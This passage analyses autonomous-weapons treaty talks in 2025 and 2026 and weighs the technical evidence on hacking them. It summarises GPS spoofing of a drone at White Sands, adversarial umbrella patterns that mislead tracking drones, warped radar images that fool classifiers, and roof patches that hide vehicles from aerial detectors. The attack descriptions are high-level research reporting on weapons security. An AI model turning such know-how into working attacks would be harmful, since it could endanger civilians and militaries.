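Hacking and spoofing fit more naturally under the regulations. In January 2026, Human Rights Watch (2026) commented on the draft text that a group of government experts was preparing for the CCW. The draft's section on preventing harm throughout a weapon's life opened with the words "in addition to their legal obligations". Human Rights Watch wanted those words deleted so that the measures would not carry less weight than the rest of the text. It gave the example of legal reviews of new weapons, which many states already have a duty to carry out. Protection against hacking would fit in the same section, and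 states would have to provide it if the whole text became binding, as Human Rights Watch wished.

### The talks of 2025 and 2026

In their recent lobbying, the two organisations have focused on subjects other than hacking and spoofing. According to Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2025*, the coalition told the CCW in March 2025 that the draft neglected ethics and human rights and lacked a prohibition on systems that target people. In May, 96 states attended informal talks at the UN in New York, where the Campaign's members warned of digital dehumanisation, bias, human rights violations and gaps in legal accountability.

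The coalition also widened its work that year to include AI systems that recommend targets to human operators. Its director, Nicole van Rooijen, described a "pipeline of harm" that starts when someone collects personal data without consent and ends when an algorithm selects a person to attack. She was concerned about the states and companies that misuse the data, though someone could also corrupt it at many points along the pipeline.

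In its August 2026 briefing for governments, Stop Killer Robots did not mention hacking, jamming or spoofing. It complained that the draft still did not deal with weapons that target people, and that the talks focused so much on compliance with existing law that they risked playing down human control. It wanted a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty within one year.

Human Rights Watch stayed closer to the draft. On 1 September Docherty told the expert group that its combination of prohibitions and regulations was "a valuable framework" (Human Rights Watch, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, 2026). A few days later Human Rights Watch (2026) wrote that autonomous weapons raise "legal, ethical, accountability, and security concerns". The security concerns could include hacking. By then 76 states supported moving to negotiations.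 Shortly before the deciding conference, Human Rights Watch warned in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) that failure to act would leave civilians "dangerously exposed" to fast-moving military technology.

The conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed opening negotiations on rules to keep machines from killing without human control or accountability. The states agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Around 100 countries had wanted binding rules, but Russia's opposition in particular weakened the outcome, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026).

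Stop Killer Robots called the result a "watered-down mandate". Human Rights Watch found it "disappointing", according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). The Campaign had already identified another route in its August briefing. Any state can propose a new protocol in writing, and if at least 65 of the convention's members agree, a negotiating conference must follow.

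The states did not decide whether the new rules will be legally binding. If they are, governments might have to prove that a weapon resists hacking and spoofing before fielding it. If they are not, a clause on hacking would have little more force than the 2019 principle.

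## Whether the technical evidence supports a ban

The only experiment the Campaign cites on its page for soldiers took place at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico on 19 June 2012. The US Department of Homeland Security had invited a team from the University of Texas to try to take over a drone with counterfeit GPS signals. The target was the university's own Hornet Mini, a civilian helicopter drone about five feet long, of a kind police forces use (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, *Drone Hack*, 2012).

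### What happened at White Sands

The drone hovered 50 to 60 feet above the desert, using GPS to help hold its position automatically. The team broadcast false GPS signals from a hilltop about 620 metres away. These signals indicated that the drone was rising, so its flight controller made it descend. The following month Todd Humphreys, who led the laboratory, told the U.S. House of Representatives that a safety pilot had taken manual control when the drone was about 10 feet above the ground to prevent a crash.

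In this and other tests, the team gained short-term control of the drone's movement in all three dimensions. But Shepard and colleagues considered it fairly easy to crash a drone with such equipment and very hard to steer one precisely. To steer it, an attacker would need to know its true position to within metres at every moment.

The result also applies mainly to civilian aircraft. The US military encrypts its own GPS signals, and the researchers thought these would be "incredibly difficult to spoof". The drone industry's association told the same House hearing that since October 2006 the Pentagon had required all newly acquired drones to carry receivers that resist spoofing. A military drone might still be vulnerable if it switches to civilian GPS when an enemy jams the military signal. Some experts suggested that this could explain how Iran captured a CIA surveillance drone in December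 2011. An Iranian engineer said that Iran had jammed the drone's control link and then spoofed its GPS, but Shepard and colleagues called the Iranian claims "highly questionable".

A ground controller had told the Hornet Mini where to hover, and a pilot was standing by; the drone was not choosing targets. A remotely piloted drone that navigated by civilian GPS could be misled in the same way, and Humphreys warned that a crewed aircraft could be too. If the false signals shifted a plane's position gradually, he said, the autopilot and the pilots might both fail to notice.

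To use the experiment against autonomous weapons in particular, the Campaign has to assume that a false position is more dangerous when software also picks the targets. That assumption is plausible, since a pilot who expected a battlefield and saw a school playground would probably hold fire, but nobody tested it at White Sands.

### Weaknesses that autonomy adds

In 2017 the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) examined how autonomous weapons differ from other weapons. Vignard's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* lists weaknesses that autonomous weapons would share with conventional ones, such as coding errors, exposed communication links and commercial parts that may have been tampered with. Like the failures on the Pentagon's 2012 list, these weaknesses do not distinguish autonomous weapons from others. They are still serious. After a 2014 review of US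 weapon systems, the Pentagon's director of testing concluded that nearly all those tested were significantly vulnerable to cyberattack.

Other weaknesses the paper describes are specific to autonomous weapons or made worse by autonomy. If a weapon circles for a long time without contact, an intruder has longer to work undetected, and the owner may not be able to fix the software or recall the weapon. Vignard compared this with Heartbleed, a flaw that went undiscovered in many of the world's computers for nearly two and a half years.

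Machine learning makes an intrusion harder to recognise. Operators used to a system making surprising but good choices have less reason to suspect an intruder when the system surprises them again. They also often can't find out how the software reached its answer. And if they are too far removed from the weapon to intervene, its designers have taken away a backup that earlier weapons had.

Vignard drew on a meeting of experts and on comparisons with stock-market crashes and ordinary software. She did not draw on any case of an enemy hacking an autonomous weapon. She concluded that governments should bring more computer expertise into the CCW talks and keep cyber vulnerabilities in mind, but she did not argue that these vulnerabilities justified a ban.

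### Experiments on cameras and radar

Researchers have since tested adversarial inputs on drones and on software that recognises vehicles. In *FlyTrap* (2025), Xie, Fakih and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, studied drones that follow a person by camera. The person carried an umbrella printed with a pattern that made the drone come too close. The umbrella worked in every physical test on a drone the team had built, whose tracking software they knew in full. It also worked on three commercial drones, which the team captured or crashed without full knowledge of their software.

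The absence of a human pilot does matter here, because a pilot watching the video would have seen someone with an umbrella getting steadily larger. But the experiment used consumer drones following people within about 20 metres, and a military drone might carry other sensors that would reveal the mistake.

*SRAW-Attack* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) used images closer to those a weapon would process: radar pictures of ten types of vehicle, published by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. The researchers trained eight classifiers, which correctly labelled between 96 and 99.7 per cent of unaltered test images. When the researchers slightly warped the images, the classifiers mislabelled an average of 78.6 per cent of those they had previously got right. Tests on unaltered images alone would not have revealed this weakness.

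But the researchers had full access to each classifier and altered the images digitally. They acknowledged that producing the same distortions in a real radar picture "remains challenging".

Two other studies resemble the example of the painted bus roof, but their results differ. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) put printed patterns on and around real cars and photographed them from above. A sheet of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the roof cut the detection software's confidence score for the car to between roughly 20 and 34 per cent of its normal level. The researchers had full knowledge of the software, which was an older model. Strips laid around the car worked best in simulation, but the roof pattern was more effective outdoors.

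Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, attempted a harder task by using only colours that a particular printer could reproduce and seeking one pattern that would work on many vehicles from many heights. In simulated aerial scenes, the patterns defeated four object detectors at most 2.6 percentage points more often than a control decal of the same size. They worked better against some software that labels an image pixel by pixel, but their success also depended on height. When vehicles were viewed from almost directly above, the success rate against one such model fell from 69 per cent at 19 to 30 metres to under 4 per cent at 50 to 63 metres.

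The team also printed a pattern, stuck it on two die-cast model vehicles and took 24 pairs of photographs, with and without it. They found no effect, but the test was too small to rule out the effect of about 12 per cent that the simulation had predicted. However, when they fitted a separate pattern to each of 24 simulated images, all 24 patterns worked. An enemy who knows exactly what the drone will see is therefore much more dangerous than one who must prepare a single pattern to use every time.

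Both studies tried to make vehicles harder to detect. If a drone misses a tank because of a pattern on its roof, the army that bought the drone has wasted its money, but no civilian has died as a result. Xie and colleagues point out that people could use the team's umbrella to defend themselves against a drone that is stalking or attacking them. The humanitarian danger comes from the opposite error, in which a drone labels a bus as a tank. Of these four experiments, the radar study comes closest to producing that error, but it only made the classifiers choose a wrong label, without controlling which one.

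### Jamming and the preference for remote control

The Campaign's warning about wireless links also conflicts with the alternative Human Rights Watch recommended. *Making the Case* argued that armies could get many of the benefits of autonomous weapons from semi-autonomous ones, including armed drones, whose operators are also safe from enemy fire. It accepted that armed drones had raised many concerns, but attributed these more to how armies used them than to the technology. Yet if jamming is a reason to reject a weapon, it is a stronger reason to reject these drones, which cannot attack without a working link.

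In the war in Ukraine, both sides jam the radio links of small drones, which gives them a strong reason to put more of the guidance on board. Some drones now carry software that keeps following a target after the pilot loses contact near the end of the flight. Vignard had already noted the argument that jamming supports greater autonomy, because an army whose weapons need no link is harder to disable.

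Human Rights Watch can answer that weapons should be judged by what happens when the link fails. An army can program a piloted drone to hold fire and fly home when it loses contact, so jamming only makes the mission fail. A weapon that needs no link will carry on, even if its owner has just learned that the building in its path is a hospital. Human Rights Watch objected to such weapons for this reason, and it is a good argument for human control. But the argument is about owners being unable to call a weapon back, which would be a problem even if no enemy could jam signals.

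Jamming does not always force an army to choose between a useless drone and an autonomous one. In Ukraine both sides also fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which carries the pilot's commands without a radio signal. The cable limits the drone's range and can snag, but a person stays in control to the end. A treaty could also permit software that only follows a target chosen by a pilot, while prohibiting software that chooses the target itself. Negotiators would need to deal with the case where tracking software loses the original target and finds another.

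A weapon without a control link can still be deceived. It may need GPS to find its search area, and it needs a camera, radar or other sensor to find its target. Autonomy removes the need for a control link, which is the easiest part to jam, but it makes the attack depend more on data that an enemy can falsify.

### Security rules as an alternative

The other main objection to a ban is that insecure weapons need better security. The Pentagon's 2012 directive treated cyberattack and spoofing as problems for designers and testers, and the CCW's 2019 guiding principles mention them under safeguards.

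The researchers at White Sands drew a similar conclusion from their own experiment. Shepard and colleagues recommended that civilian drones weighing more than 18 pounds carry navigation systems that resist spoofing, except when flown for recreation. A system would pass if it either withstood or detected four standard attacks in a laboratory. They also wanted the government to add a digital signature to civilian GPS, so that receivers could check where a signal came from. They did not suggest keeping drones out of the sky. (Their rule would not even have covered the Hornet Mini, which weighed about 10 pounds.)

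In 2013, Human Rights Watch identified a limitation of any fixed set of tests, doubting that testers could anticipate an enemy who adapts. It had no experiment to cite then, but there is one now. Xie and colleagues ran recorded video through a published system for detecting attacks on tracking software. The system detected 61 per cent of attacks that used the original umbrella pattern, but fewer than 3 per cent after the team redesigned the pattern to evade that system. Another defence still flagged about half of the redesigned attacks, but it flagged an ordinary umbrella even more often, so an operator would soon have learned to ignore it.

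Defences can still be worth having. In the radar study, special training reduced the attack's success rate against one classifier from 82 to 63 per cent. That reduction is too small to make the classifier safe, but a real enemy would also lack the researchers' full access to the software and would have to produce the effect on a battlefield. Perfect security is the wrong standard, because Vignard thought it unlikely that any weapon system could be completely invulnerable.

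A stronger reply is that security rules would be hard to enforce. Human Rights Watch made this point about legal reviews, in which a government checks whether a new weapon would break international law. In 2016 fewer than 30 states were known to have a process for such reviews, no international body monitored them, and no state was known to have abandoned a weapon because it failed one. Security tests would probably be even more secret, because publishing the results would show a government's enemies where to attack.

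That is a serious weakness in any treaty that only tells states to test their weapons. But a government could also break a ban in secret, and inspectors would have trouble telling from the outside whether a drone's software needed human approval to fire. Human Rights Watch argued that a complete ban is easier to enforce because any use of the weapon is a violation. This advantage is smaller under the two-part treaty, which would require inspectors to judge how much control a person had.

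### One flaw in a thousand weapons

The best technical argument for treating autonomous weapons differently is about scale. Vignard pointed out that a flaw in shared software exists in every weapon that runs it. Conventional weapons have this problem too, but a flaw may go unnoticed for longer in autonomous weapons because their operators are further away.

Suppose an army sends out 1,000 autonomous drones, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of a fault that makes it attack the wrong object. If the faults are independent, the army should expect one wrong attack, with a 37 per cent chance of none and less than one chance in a thousand of more than five.

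Now suppose the drones have no independent faults but share one flaw, which the enemy has a 1 per cent chance of finding and exploiting. The expected number of wrong attacks is 1 per cent of 1,000, or ten, but there is a 99 per cent chance of none and a 1 per cent chance that all 1,000 drones attack the wrong objects in a single event.

The average is ten times higher only because the enemy's chance of exploiting the flaw is set at 1 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent in the other case. If both were 0.1 per cent, the average would be one wrong attack in each case. The shared flaw would still be more frightening, because an army can investigate and learn from one wrong attack, but 1,000 at once could start a war.

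If a person must approve each strike and rejects nine out of ten wrong ones, an enemy who exploits the flaw causes about 100 wrong strikes instead of 1,000, and the expected number of wrong strikes falls from ten to one. Approval also slows the attack. If 20 people each need two minutes per strike, the whole attack lasts 100 minutes, and reports of the first mistakes may arrive soon enough for a commander to stop the remaining strikes.

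These benefits depend on the reviewers having information that the enemy has not corrupted. If all 20 look at the same map with the same false position, they may approve every strike. At White Sands the safety pilot was on hand to intervene if the drone drifted out of control, but a reviewer at a distant base may see only what the drone transmits. Expecting reviewers to reject nine out of ten may also be optimistic, because people in the Tomahawk studies tended to accept a computer's wrong recommendations. Stop Killer Robots also doubts that a commander could analyse all the data such weapons would produce. And if an intruder can send the firing command directly, the drones can strike without the reviewers' approval.

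An army could get some of the protection without having a person approve each strike. It could release the drones in groups of 50 and examine the results before sending more, or install different software in different groups so that no single flaw affected them all, though weapons with different software are harder to test and to use together. A remotely piloted fleet might need the same precautions, since its control stations could share a flaw too.

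The fleet example therefore supports limiting how many autonomous weapons an army releases at once and how long they operate, and requiring a reliable way to stop them. It supports a ban most clearly for weapons that nobody can monitor or recall after launch. The Campaign already wants to ban those weapons because they lack meaningful human control, whether or not anyone could hack them.
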